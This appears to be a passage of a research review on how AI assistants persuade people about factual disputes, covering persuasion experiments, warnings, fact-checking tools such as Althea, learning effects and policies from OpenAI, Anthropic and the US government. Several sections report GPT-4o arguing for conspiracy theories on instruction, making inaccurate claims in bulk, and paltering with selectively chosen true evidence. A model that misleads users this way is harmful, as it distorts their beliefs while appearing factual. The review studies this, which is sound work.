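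Arguing for the truth had some advantages. In the experiment with the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. The share who would publish a post against a theory rose by 22 percentage points after an AI argued against it. When an AI argued for a theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by at most about nine points, which could be due to chance.

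Corrections also worked. When participants learned that GPT-4o had misled them and read a rebuttal of its false claims, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But they received this correction right after the conversation, and it addressed the specific claims GPT-4o had made. An ordinary user who has been misled is unlikely to receive such a precise correction.

The students who discussed physics, probability and other factual questions with an AI also showed some ability to recognise the truth. The earlier comparison left open whether they judged the arguments or just the AI's record. Jones and colleagues found that on the first question, before the AI had a record, it persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the true answer and 57% when it argued for the false one. The students felt sure about these questions, unlike the final ones on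 which true answers had no advantage.

### More claims, fewer of them true

A model that tries to persuade people with facts may also get more of the facts wrong. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points on average. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, while some strategies that appealed to people's values did worse than the instruction simply to persuade. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

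The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was less accurate when instructed to use information. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. A user would therefore see about ten inaccurate claims per conversation in the first case and about two in the second.

The false claims were probably a by-product of the search for more material, since a model that has to keep producing facts may run short of true ones. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the versions they tested, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims.

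The volume of text AI produces also explains much of its persuasive advantage over people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. Although the debaters chose the political issues and were paid for time to research them, the AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

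The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

People hardly noticed false claims. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, so a user's feeling of having learned a lot is poor evidence that an answer was true.

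These effects mostly faded. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

The results may not conflict with those of *Just the Facts*, even though shorter replies there, with about a third fewer claims, worked as well as longer ones. The AI in the debating experiment lost only 4.2 points when it was limited, a drop that was probably too small to detect in the conspiracy experiment. The subjects also differ, since opinions about a policy can depend on dozens of considerations, while one fact can settle part of a factual dispute. Someone who thinks the moon landing was fake because the flag seems to wave may need to know only that a rod along the top edge held it out.

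These political experiments are weaker evidence about factual disputes than their size suggests, because they measured whether people came to agree with a policy, and a policy has no correct level of support. The finding that does apply to factual disputes is that people find many claims convincing and can't easily tell which are false.

### How true evidence can mislead

A user who checks every claim can still reach the wrong conclusion if the assistant has left out the evidence on the other side. Suppose two friends disagree about whether a food supplement shortens colds. Each trial has a 70% chance of a favourable result if the supplement works, and a 30% chance, through luck, if it doesn't. Researchers have run ten independent trials of the same size, four favourable and six unfavourable. Before seeing any of them, the friends think the supplement is equally likely to work or not.

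Each favourable trial multiplies the odds that the supplement works by 0.7 / 0.3, or 7/3, and each unfavourable trial multiplies them by 3/7. Taken together, the ten trials give odds of

(7/3)⁴ × (3/7)⁶ = (3/7)² ≈ 0.18

That is a probability of about 16%. Suppose the assistant shows only three of the favourable trials, quoting them accurately and linking to the right papers. A reader who treats these three as all the evidence gets odds of (7/3)³, or almost 13 to 1, which is a probability of about 93%.

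A more careful reader might know that there were ten trials and that the assistant looked for three favourable ones to show. This reader would consider how likely the assistant was to find three. The chance that at least three of ten trials are favourable is 99.8% if the supplement works and still 61.7% if it doesn't, so the odds that it works are now only about 1.6 to 1.

| What the reader takes into account | Probability that the supplement works |
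|---|---|
| Three favourable trials, as if there were no others | 93% |
| The same three, picked from ten because they were favourable | 62% |
| All ten trials | 16% |

Nothing in the assistant's answer was false, and a program that checks whether each citation supports its sentence would find no errors. The reader mistook a selection for the whole, as people did with the cut quotation on the windmill poster. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, and suspect that GPT-4o did it when it had to promote conspiracy theories with true claims.

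An evidence-only answer is no safer from this, since readers would reach the same 93% if the assistant showed the three trials without comment.

Evidence can be selected one-sidedly without anyone intending to mislead. If one friend asks the assistant for studies that show the supplement works, a search will tend to return favourable trials, and a helpful assistant may list them. The other friend could ask for studies that show it doesn't work and receive an equally accurate list. Each would then have better evidence for their own side and more reason to think the other is being stubborn.

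To judge the evidence, the friends therefore also need to know how the assistant chose it. If the assistant says it found ten trials and six were unfavourable, they can correct for the selection even if they read only three of the ten. They still have to trust the assistant's count, but they can check a count more easily than a general claim to be balanced.

### Whether warnings help

An assistant, or the website that hosts it, could instead warn users that its evidence may be one-sided. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tried this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to an AI that argued about a political topic, some participants read a short warning that language models can make mistakes, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that the models may select information to favour one side.

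The warnings worked surprisingly well for their length. Without one, people's views moved about 8.4 points on a 100-point scale toward the side the AI took. Warnings cut that shift by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would take didn't clearly protect them further. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general.

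Warnings worked much less well in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment at DeepMind, where people still followed wrong explanations. Several differences could explain this. Jain and colleagues warned people that the information might be misleading, while Orchinik and Rand described a motive and a method. Participants in the DeepMind experiment were also judging facts, often on subjects they knew little about, and someone who suspects an answer is one-sided may still not know what it left out.

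The political experiments can't show whether a warning makes people more discerning or just harder to persuade, since the AI always tried to change people's views and the topics had reasonable arguments on both sides. This difference matters for an assistant that is usually right. If it answers 90 of 100 disputes correctly, a warning that halves the effect of every answer would weaken 90 helpful answers along with 10 harmful ones.

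There is some evidence that an AI with strong facts on its side would lose less of its persuasive effect. In *Just the Facts*, people who knew that the AI would try to change their minds lowered their belief by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard dialogue. The researchers estimated at least a 97% probability that this version kept at least half of the standard effect. But they told people only about the AI's aim and didn't suggest that its facts might be selective. That suggestion could have made people doubt a correct answer too.

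## How well people judge claims once the assistant is gone

The experiments on persuasion and warnings mostly measured what people believed within minutes of reading an AI's answer. But someone who asks an assistant about one doubtful post will soon see others, and will judge most of them without the assistant. The earlier answer can still help if the user remembers the correction when the same claim reappears, or if it made the user better at judging claims in general.

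Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, gives the example of a claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly. The only evidence is a trial on trained athletes, so the right answer is that the evidence is insufficient. Remembering that answer teaches a user about one drink, but a user who has learned to ask whether the people in a study are like the people in the claim can ask the same thing about a reading app for adults that researchers have tested only on children.

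A skill is harder to keep than a correction because people have to remember to use it at the right moment. Trattner cites older research in which people seldom noticed, unless prompted, that a rule they already knew applied to a new case.

A test of unaided skill also needs a suitable comparison group. Trattner (2026) gives a made-up example in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, in which people judge 70% of new claims correctly after practising with an AI, 70% after practising without one, and 60% after no practice. Practising with the AI helped, but no more than practising without it. Trattner also warns against confusing the loss of a tool with the loss of a skill. Someone who judges 84% of claims correctly with an assistant and 61% without it may have scored 61% before ever using it.

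### Althea against an ordinary web search

In an experiment by Churina and colleagues, one group of American adults got Althea's verdict with its sources. Another used Althea's guided version to explore the evidence, choosing among several ways of checking a claim. For comparison, a self-search group checked claims on the web without Althea, and a control group read unrelated news. Ten days later, those who came back judged claims without Althea.

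| Group | Correct after the first session | Same claims ten days later | New claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and sources | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Self-search | 73.2% | Not tested | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

About a third of the benefit of the corrections lasted ten days. Among people who returned, the two Althea groups had finished the first session about 26 points ahead of the news group. Ten days later, they were still eight or nine points ahead on the same claims, even though the researchers had not told participants in between which claims were true.

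On new claims, both Althea groups did about as well as people who had only read the news, so having used Althea gave them no benefit. Their accuracy was more than 20 points lower than in the first session, but the drop doesn't mean Althea had damaged their judgment, because the news group did no better.

The self-search group did far better on new claims than the other groups. However, Churina and colleagues recruited this group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and only 45.8% of its members returned, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. If the weaker or less interested members dropped out, the group's average would have risen even if nobody had learned anything.

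The researchers checked in several ways whether members who did better in the first session were more likely to return. Returning members had judged 75.8% of claims correctly in that session, compared with 71.0% for those who didn't return, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also removed roughly the top third of the returning members' scores, in case the best had been more likely to return. This lowered the average to between 63% and 67%, depending on the group they were matching. The average was still above those of the other groups, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because fewer people were left.

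They also calculated that the missing members would have had to average 43% to 48% for the advantage to disappear. That would be very low for people who had scored 71% ten days earlier, so dropout alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

A harder problem is that some of these people may have searched again in the second session. In the first session they could use any website or tool, possibly including a chatbot. Ten days later, supposedly with no tools, they did slightly better on claims they had never seen. It would be surprising if a few minutes of practice had taught them to judge claims without help as well as they could with the whole web available. The study ran online, and the researchers had no record of what this group looked up.

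The paper gives one example of the self-search group's instructions, an invitation to search the web about a claim on drug arrests. That claim is not among the ten listed for the other groups' first session, so it is unclear whether the self-search group practised on different claims or saw the invitation again at the follow-up.

If some participants did search again, the result would still matter, because it would mean that people who had practised checking claims kept doing it. But that would be a lasting habit rather than better unaided judgment, and searching can strengthen false beliefs when it turns up poor information. The test also had only five new claims, so the result depends a lot on which ones the researchers picked.

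The guided group's result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that people learn more when an assistant withholds its verdict, because the guided version withheld less than its description suggests. It passed on fact-checkers' ratings, and early in a published conversation it announced an interim decision of "Not Enough Evidence." Churina and colleagues also write that this group received a verdict from the system after reviewing the evidence.

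Guidance led people to check claims in more ways. In the first session, the guided group used about four of the five kinds of checking that the researchers counted, while the verdict group used about three. Ten days later, the guided group still reported using more kinds. But people who had used more kinds of checking were no more accurate at the follow-up.

### A Socratic chatbot in three countries

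*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* tested corrections of false captions on genuine photographs in the United States, India and Singapore. One photograph showed an Amish parade in Ohio in 2020, but its caption described 200,000 Amish people registering to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024.

Some participants got the original caption and a link to the source article, and others also got a written explanation. A chatbot took another group through five steps of questions about the picture, the source and the evidence before giving its verdict. A control group saw unrelated news. A week later, 2,142 people judged more claims, at first without help.

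The table shows differences from the control group in discernment, which the researchers measured on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Format | Immediate gain | Change over the following week |
|---|---|---|
| Links | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Written explanation | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Socratic chatbot | +0.06 | −0.10 |

Only the chatbot's immediate gain was statistically significant. It was about a tenth of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.097), which few users would notice. The later decline was slightly larger than the gain, so the chatbot group may have ended up a little below the control group. However, the decline could be due to chance (*p* = .090).

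The links were the closest these experiments came to an evidence-only answer, and they neither helped nor harmed discernment. In the first session, they made people less willing to share false claims, by about as much as the written explanation and the chatbot's five steps of questions did.

The decline after using the chatbot was close to zero in the United States (−0.007) and larger in India (−0.163) and Singapore (−0.145), though each of these figures could be due to chance.

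The researchers also compared people who saw a repeated claim at the follow-up with people who saw a new one. In India, the chatbot group declined by a similar amount on repeated and new claims. In Singapore, the decline came from repeated claims, while every format did slightly better than the control on new ones. In the United States, all three formats did better than the control on repeated claims and about as well as the control on new ones. Because links, explanations and the chatbot all showed this pattern, the researchers attribute it to people having seen the claims before.

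Only the Indian result suggests that the chatbot made people worse at judging claims it had never discussed. The strongest figure for India, a fall of 0.528 points, is noisy because its baseline is a single false claim from the first session. A formal test found no evidence that the formats' effects differed between countries (*p* = .77). The data can be divided in so many ways that some differences will look convincing by chance, so it is safer to treat the results as one small, uncertain decline than to look for national explanations.

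Published conversations suggest that the questions taught so little because participants could get through all five steps without checking anything themselves. After showing an American participant the parade's original caption, the chatbot asked whether the claim named the same state and year. The question nearly gave away the answer, but the participant replied that Ohio has many Amish people, which made the march "more truthful". The chatbot then pointed out the mismatch itself, asked another question and delivered its verdict.

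### A month of talking to a persuasive AI

One conversation may be too little practice. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged four news headlines with pictures, two real and two fabricated. They then discussed each item with GPT-4o, which had instructions to persuade them of the right answer, and judged it again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

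Talking to the AI raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. But unaided accuracy on new items after the conversations fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Accuracy at the start of a session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise).

The scores from the start of each session are better evidence of lasting skill, because two weeks had passed since the previous conversation. People who have just discussed four news items with an AI may be tired or still in the habit of leaving the work to it, and the researchers suggest that this explains part of the larger drop. So the study gives good reason to doubt that the conversations taught people to spot fakes, but much weaker reason to think that people lost skill over the month.

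The study has no group that did the same sessions without AI. Such a group might also have become less accurate, for example because people were bored by the third session. Or it might have improved with practice, in which case the AI would have done more harm than the figures suggest.

Each stage had only four items, which adds another uncertainty because one mistake changes a person's score by 25 points. Averaging over 67 people smooths out individual luck, but not differences in difficulty between sessions. The researchers' analysis adjusts for differences between people but not between items. Nearly all of the decline came from fabricated items, on which accuracy after the conversations fell by about 26 points over the four weeks. People may have become less vigilant, as the researchers suspect, or the last session's fakes may have been more convincing.

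The researchers also used an AI to classify the conversations, and compared the classifications with how well people recognised fabricated news. Guiding questions correlated with higher accuracy both before AI help (0.46) and in the unaided test afterwards (0.29). Conversations in which the AI gave away the answer at the start correlated with lower accuracy before help (−0.31).

These figures can't show that asking questions first taught anyone anything, though defenders of that approach would welcome them. The AI knew each person's initial answer, and it argued with people who were wrong and agreed with people who were right, so those who were already good at spotting fakes had a different kind of conversation. The researchers also compared up to 21 conversational strategies with three measures of accuracy, so about three correlations could look significant by chance.

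People tended to do worse in the later unaided test when the AI had asked them how confident they were (a correlation of −0.42). This correlation has the same weaknesses as the others, but it is a reason not to assume that every prompt to reflect will help.

### More doubt or better judgment

The results of a smaller experiment seem more encouraging. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI*, showed 31 people nine social media posts about climate change and asked them to rate each from −5 (not credible) to +5 (completely credible). Every post combined a scientific map from a credible institution with a misleading headline. Participants rated three posts on their own, then three with advice from ChatGPT and Gemini, then three more on their own.

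The average rating was −1.20 before the advice, −2.29 with it and −1.98 afterwards. People also cited evidence for their ratings more often than at the start, even after the advice was gone. The researchers conclude that participants kept some of the improvement in their reasoning.

Because all nine posts were misleading, someone who had only become more suspicious would have given the same ratings. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that greater scepticism isn't the same as better calibration. The change in the reasons people gave is more promising, but everything happened in one session, so participants may have copied the style of explanation they had read a few minutes earlier. The study also had no group that rated all nine posts without advice, and people might have grown more critical anyway after seeing a few misleading headlines.

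### Explanations, hints and complete answers

Better-controlled evidence about format comes from a nutrition study. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or protein. Each question depended on one fact, for example, that avocados are high in fat. Participants met each fact three times, with different meals each time. The first question tested what they already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested whether they had learned the fact.

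The researchers tested a different form of AI help in each of three experiments. Each experiment also included some questions after which participants learned only whether they had been right, and others after which they also got an explanation. The learning scores below show roughly what share of the possible improvement people had made by the last question.

| AI help tested | Learning with the AI help | Learning when told only right or wrong | Learning when also given an explanation |
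|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

People who saw the AI's recommendation and explanation together learned no more than people who were told only whether their answers were right. Answering before seeing the recommendation didn't help them learn either, although this kind of cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance. But when the AI said that avocados are high in fat and left people to choose a meal themselves, they learned about as much as when they answered first and then saw an explanation. Gajos and Mamykina repeated this last experiment with new participants and got the same result.

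Leaving out the recommendation didn't seem to make people less accurate while they were using the assistant. People who saw only the explanation improved on their earlier answers at least as much as people in the other experiments who got a recommendation. This is partly because the explanation left users only one easy step from the answer. Restoring the missing sentences to the windmill quotation would leave a similar step, but in many disputes no single fact comes so close to settling the matter.

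The AI in these experiments was always right. The whole test took most people about six minutes, so it didn't measure how much they remembered a week later. Participants learned facts about food rather than how to check a claim. Recognising avocado in a new meal takes more than remembering an answer, but it doesn't show that someone could judge a doubtful headline. People who enjoy demanding mental work learned more from the explanations alone than people who enjoy it less (0.39 compared with 0.26), so this format may be least helpful to people who want a quick answer.

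In an experiment described by Trattner, Bastani and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison over a longer period in mathematics teaching. High-school students practised with an unrestricted chatbot, with one that gave hints instead of answers, or with no chatbot. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the unrestricted chatbot did worse than those who had practised without a chatbot. The hints largely prevented this loss.

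This is good evidence that complete answers can replace practice that students need. It is less clear that hints teach more than ordinary practice, because they may only have avoided the harm done by complete answers. The students also had a reason to practise mathematics, whereas two friends who ask an assistant to settle an argument may never have intended to check the claim themselves. If so, a quick answer doesn't replace any practice.

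Results from other fields are mixed. Trattner describes a decision-making experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which people did better with AI help, and the researchers found neither learning nor a loss of skill afterwards. The same paper cites a study of colonoscopies in which doctors' detection rate for growths called adenomas in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their hospitals introduced AI. Other things may have changed between the two periods, but the study suggests that experienced people who use AI regularly may have more skill to lose than beginners who use it once.

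### Whether effort or a missing verdict makes the difference

The links in the three-country study did not leave people better at judging new claims, which suggests that withholding the verdict is not enough to build skill. Althea's guided version did not improve people's judgment of new claims either, but it is a poor test because its users got verdicts anyway. Trattner also mentions a two-session study that compared ways of presenting an AI's help with checking claims, but the difference at the later session was too uncertain to settle the question.

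People can still learn when they are given a verdict. In all three nutrition experiments, people learned well when they answered first and then found out whether they were right and why. Trattner also cites a 2025 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which explanations improved people's later unaided decisions by contrasting the right answer with a likely misconception. For the windmill poster, an assistant using this approach might explain that estimates of the payback time already include the steel.

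Effort doesn't explain the results by itself either. Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation takes more effort than reading it straight away, but people who answered first learned no more about nutrition. The Socratic chatbot took more work to use than a link, and its users' discernment declined more. With Althea, people who explored the evidence found the task about as demanding as people who read a verdict did, even though they used more kinds of checking.

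How well people judge claims on their own may depend on whether they have carried out the step they will later need to do alone. Trattner builds a theory on this idea and calls the step a check. For the sports drink, the check is to compare the people in the trial with the people the claim is about. In the theory, people learn the same amount from a genuine attempt whether they made it because they doubted the assistant or because the task required it. This holds even if they got it wrong, as long as a correct explanation follows.

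This theory fits several of the results. People who got only the fact about avocados had to apply it to the meals themselves, while people who got a recommendation could skip that step. The self-search group had to find and weigh evidence, whereas Althea did much of this for its users. But the theory doesn't easily explain why people who chose a meal and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned nothing, since they had made an attempt and then received a correct explanation. Trattner treats this case as outside the theory, which covers only explanations from a source other than the assistant. The theory draws on earlier research but still needs its own experiment, because the paper's computer simulations only work out what follows from the theory's assumptions.

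The evidence doesn't establish that making people work for an answer or withholding a verdict builds lasting skill. It leans towards having people check claims themselves, mainly because of a six-minute nutrition test and a self-search group that the researchers didn't assign at random. None of these experiments tested how giving people a probability affects their later judgments.

Teaching people to judge claims can have lasting effects. Trattner cites school lessons and a podcast that taught people to assess claims about medical treatments and still helped them a year later. But *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* cites an hour of teacher-led media-literacy training in India that produced no measurable improvement. Given that result, it isn't surprising that a short conversation with a chatbot did little.

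An assistant could also give its verdict but leave the user something to work out. Trattner proposes telling people that the evidence about the sports drink is insufficient, then asking which change to the trial would alter that judgment. The choices include running the trial for ten weeks instead of eight, using younger athletes, and using adults who don't exercise regularly. Only the last would change the judgment, and people can't work that out by copying the verdict.

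## What assistants should do by default

A question about the sports-drink trial might help someone who wants practice, but most people who ask an assistant which side is right don't say what kind of answer they want. Developers therefore have to choose what kind the assistant gives by default.

### What developers and governments ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that on factual questions, the company's models should favour the position with the strongest scientific support. On subjects with several serious positions, models should present the best case for each, with space in proportion to how widely people accept it and how good its evidence is. The *Model Spec* doesn't specify whether acceptance or evidence should count for more when they conflict, as they do when a claim is popular but poorly supported. Where there is no valid opposing view, models should answer plainly and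 avoid false neutrality.

OpenAI also limits how much a model should try to persuade a user. In one of its examples, a user believes the Earth is flat because the horizon looks flat. The model explains that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts. If the user simply insists that the Earth is flat, the model replies that scientists disagree and drops the subject. The model gives its verdict first, then as much evidence as the user is interested in.

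Models should express doubt in ordinary words such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. This spares users a number they may misread, but people can react very differently to "pretty sure" and "pretty confident". OpenAI ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. When to hedge also depends on how much a hedge reduces the value of a right answer and the harm of a wrong one. If the two reductions matter equally, a model should hedge only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. If reducing the harm matters four times as much, it should hedge whenever it is less than 80% sure.

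Two friends on opposite sides of a dispute should also get the same facts, because OpenAI doesn't want the factual part of an answer to depend on how the user phrases the question. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Many disputes reach an assistant as questions with such premises, like NPR's question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled.

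Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, gives more weight to users' own judgment. Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to prefer approaches that help people weigh evidence, because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all in one direction could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Claude may still call a claim false, and Anthropic treats giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. An assistant that withheld its verdict on the windmill poster just to avoid an argument would break that rule.

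Anthropic doesn't object to people relying on an AI as they would on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided their trust depends on how reliable the source is. Few users of any assistant meet that condition, since they seldom learn whether its answers were right. Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when official scientific or government bodies disagree. In May 2025, xAI published instructions that likewise told its assistant, Grok, not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app focus on factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, so they don't cover most factual disputes between friends.

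*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), requires "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in the language models the US government buys. The models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless a user's prompt asks for them.

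Agencies have been putting the memo into practice. The Department of Energy (2026) applied it to its own purchases in May, and the Pentagon sent guidance to its acquisition leaders in October, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, has also written contract language for AI. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a draft, partly over "unbiased AI principles". The agency issued its language at the start of October, before formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contracting staff could use it immediately, though *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026)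 gives 19 October as the effective date.

These rules cover what the government buys, so they don't directly govern the chatbots people use on their phones. They also allow several formats, since an explained verdict and a set of quotations can both be truthful and neutral. The rules are harder to apply when people treat a factual answer as political. A buyer who dislikes wind power might see a correct verdict on the windmill poster as partisan, and a cautious company might respond by arguing both sides of a settled question.

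### What assistants do and what users want

Models don't always behave as described in their developers' documents. Wack and Warren found that Grok's replies on X mostly give a verdict and refer vaguely to reports or searches, which leaves users without evidence they can check.

An assistant that quotes evidence also has to respond to it sensibly. Ashkinaze and colleagues, who found that models hardly distinguished reliable news sites from unreliable ones, also measured whether new figures moved the models towards the truth. The figures ranged from a third of the correct answer to three times it. The models changed their answers about as much when a figure took them further from the truth as when it brought them closer. They used outside information best on the sets of questions where their first answers were already most accurate. If current assistants share this weakness, users have most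 reason to look at the evidence on subjects the assistant knows least about.

In a survey of 299 American users of language models, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that majorities favoured three standards. A model should change its answer more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones, change it more when a claim brings it closer to the truth, and keep a correct answer when someone contradicts it. Most respondents also expected to trust and use a model less if it broke any of these standards. The questions were about principles, so the results can't show whether people would notice a violation in an ordinary answer.

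Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025, and 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about a medical question, compared with 59% for everyday information such as recipes and trips. Nearly everyone reported checking answers at least some of the time, usually by searching online or reading the AI's sources. Asking the AI how confident it was was among the least common checks. People may overstate how much they check, since most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never clicked on a source.

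In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence", which is the opposite of OpenAI's default. Some considered a label enough for simple questions, and others found percentages vague because the AI didn't show how it had worked them out. They liked seeing the exact words an answer drew on, because this saved them effort and could reveal that the AI had made something up. Several had followed an AI's links to pages that didn't exist. A sample of eight people, some of them teenagers, can't show what most users want, but their preference for quoted passages fits the evidence on checking.

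Three changes OpenAI made in early 2026 favour an early verdict. In January it reduced the time one of its models spent thinking before it answered, because users preferred faster responses. In February it adjusted another model to put the most important information first more reliably, and in March it cut unnecessary caveats.

### Two disputes under five defaults

The dispute over the windmill poster is settled, but the origin of Covid-19 is still open, and official bodies disagree about it. The US Director of National Intelligence reported in June 2023 that the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured infection from an animal. In January 2025 the CIA also favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence. In June 2025 an expert group at the World Health Organization (WHO) found that the available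 evidence favoured an animal origin, but it kept every hypothesis open because China hadn't supplied data the group had requested.

The table shows what each default might produce.

| Default | The windmill poster | The origin of Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first, with quoted evidence | False. The average wind farm returns about 20 times the energy that went into it. *Beneath: Hughes's full passage, including the remark about poor sites, and Science Feedback's estimate.* | Not settled. An infected animal and a laboratory accident are both possible. *Beneath: the conclusions of the WHO group and the CIA, with their dates.* |
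| Evidence first, verdict on request | *Hughes's full passage and the payback estimates.* I have a view on this and can give it to you. | *The official conclusions, then passages on the Wuhan market and on the city's virus laboratories.* I can also tell you how I weigh these. |
| Format chosen by the AI's confidence | *High confidence, so an explained verdict:* False. The poster leaves out the sentences about good sites. | *Low confidence in either origin, so passages on both and no verdict.* |
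| Format chosen by the user | *For someone who prefers short answers:* False. *For someone who prefers sources: the passages.* | *Short:* Nobody knows yet. *Sources: the official conclusions.* |
| Question-first, if the user wants to learn | Where did this text first appear, and what comes before and after it? | What would you expect investigators to find if the virus came from a market animal? And if it came from a laboratory? |

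### A verdict with quoted evidence beside it

This default serves people who want to end an argument quickly. They can stop after the first line, which takes a few seconds, and anyone with doubts can read on. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources gave people some protection from wrong answers but explanations didn't, so the explanation should probably be short.

The weakness is that an assistant may look for passages that support a verdict it has already reached. If the verdict is wrong, the quotations will be one-sided too. Si and colleagues found no clear sign that passages protected people who also saw the AI's wrong explanation. An assistant can partly remedy this by always including the best passage against the verdict and stating how many sources it found on each side. In the windmill example, the opposing passage is Hughes's remark about poor sites, which shows why "could"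 isn't quite wrong.

On an open question, the verdict should describe the state of the evidence. "Not settled" is the right verdict on where Covid-19 came from, but it can be too broad. The US agencies that disagreed about the origin all judged that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon. If one of the friends claims that someone did, "not settled" would give the claim more credit than it deserves. The assistant has to separate what is still open from what the evidence already counts against.

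### Evidence first, with the verdict on request

Showing the passages first suits two friends who don't trust each other's assistants, and anyone who needs to defend a conclusion to other people. Si and colleagues found that reading passages takes longer than reading an explanation. Having to ask for the verdict is also a form of cognitive forcing. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but hardly changed overall accuracy.

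This default works better for the dispute over Covid-19's origin than for the one over the windmill, where it risks false balance. Someone who reads the conclusions of the WHO group and the CIA side by side learns that competent bodies disagree and how sure each is. The passages about the virus itself are harder to assess, because few readers can judge what genetic traces from market stalls prove.

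OpenAI considers it a lie by omission to withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. An assistant that leaves out its verdict but openly offers to give it isn't hiding it, provided the offer is noticeable. An offer at the end of an answer can also look like a trick to keep people talking. In March 2026, OpenAI reduced teaser phrases such as "If you want…", which an assistant might use to make this offer.

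### A format chosen by the AI's confidence

Under this default, the assistant gives a verdict when it is confident and shows evidence when it isn't. In principle, this lets users spend their time on the claims where their own judgment helps most. DeepMind's data give a rough idea of the benefit. The accuracy figures from Jain and colleagues imply that their AI was right on about 92% of the sentences above its confidence cut-off. If users accepted those verdicts and judged the 280 sentences below the cut-off from evidence as accurately as the participants did, they would be right about 89.6% of the time, two percentage points more than if they accepted every verdict.

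In the same data, about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences above the confidence cut-off, so a confidence-based rule would have delivered more than half of the errors as plain verdicts. That confidence score was fairly well calibrated, and a commercial assistant that just rates its own confidence may do worse.

Someone also has to choose the cut-off. Jain and colleagues used 0.62 because accuracy peaked around there, but when they passed the low-confidence sentences to people, a range of cut-offs below 0.74 did better than the AI alone. The best choice for one user depends on what is at stake. Suppose a user judging from evidence is right with probability *u*, a right answer is worth *B*, and the extra reading costs *c*. If *s* is the chance that the AI's verdict is right, showing evidence is worthwhile when

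(*u* − *s*)*B* > *c*, which means *s* < *u* − *c*/*B*

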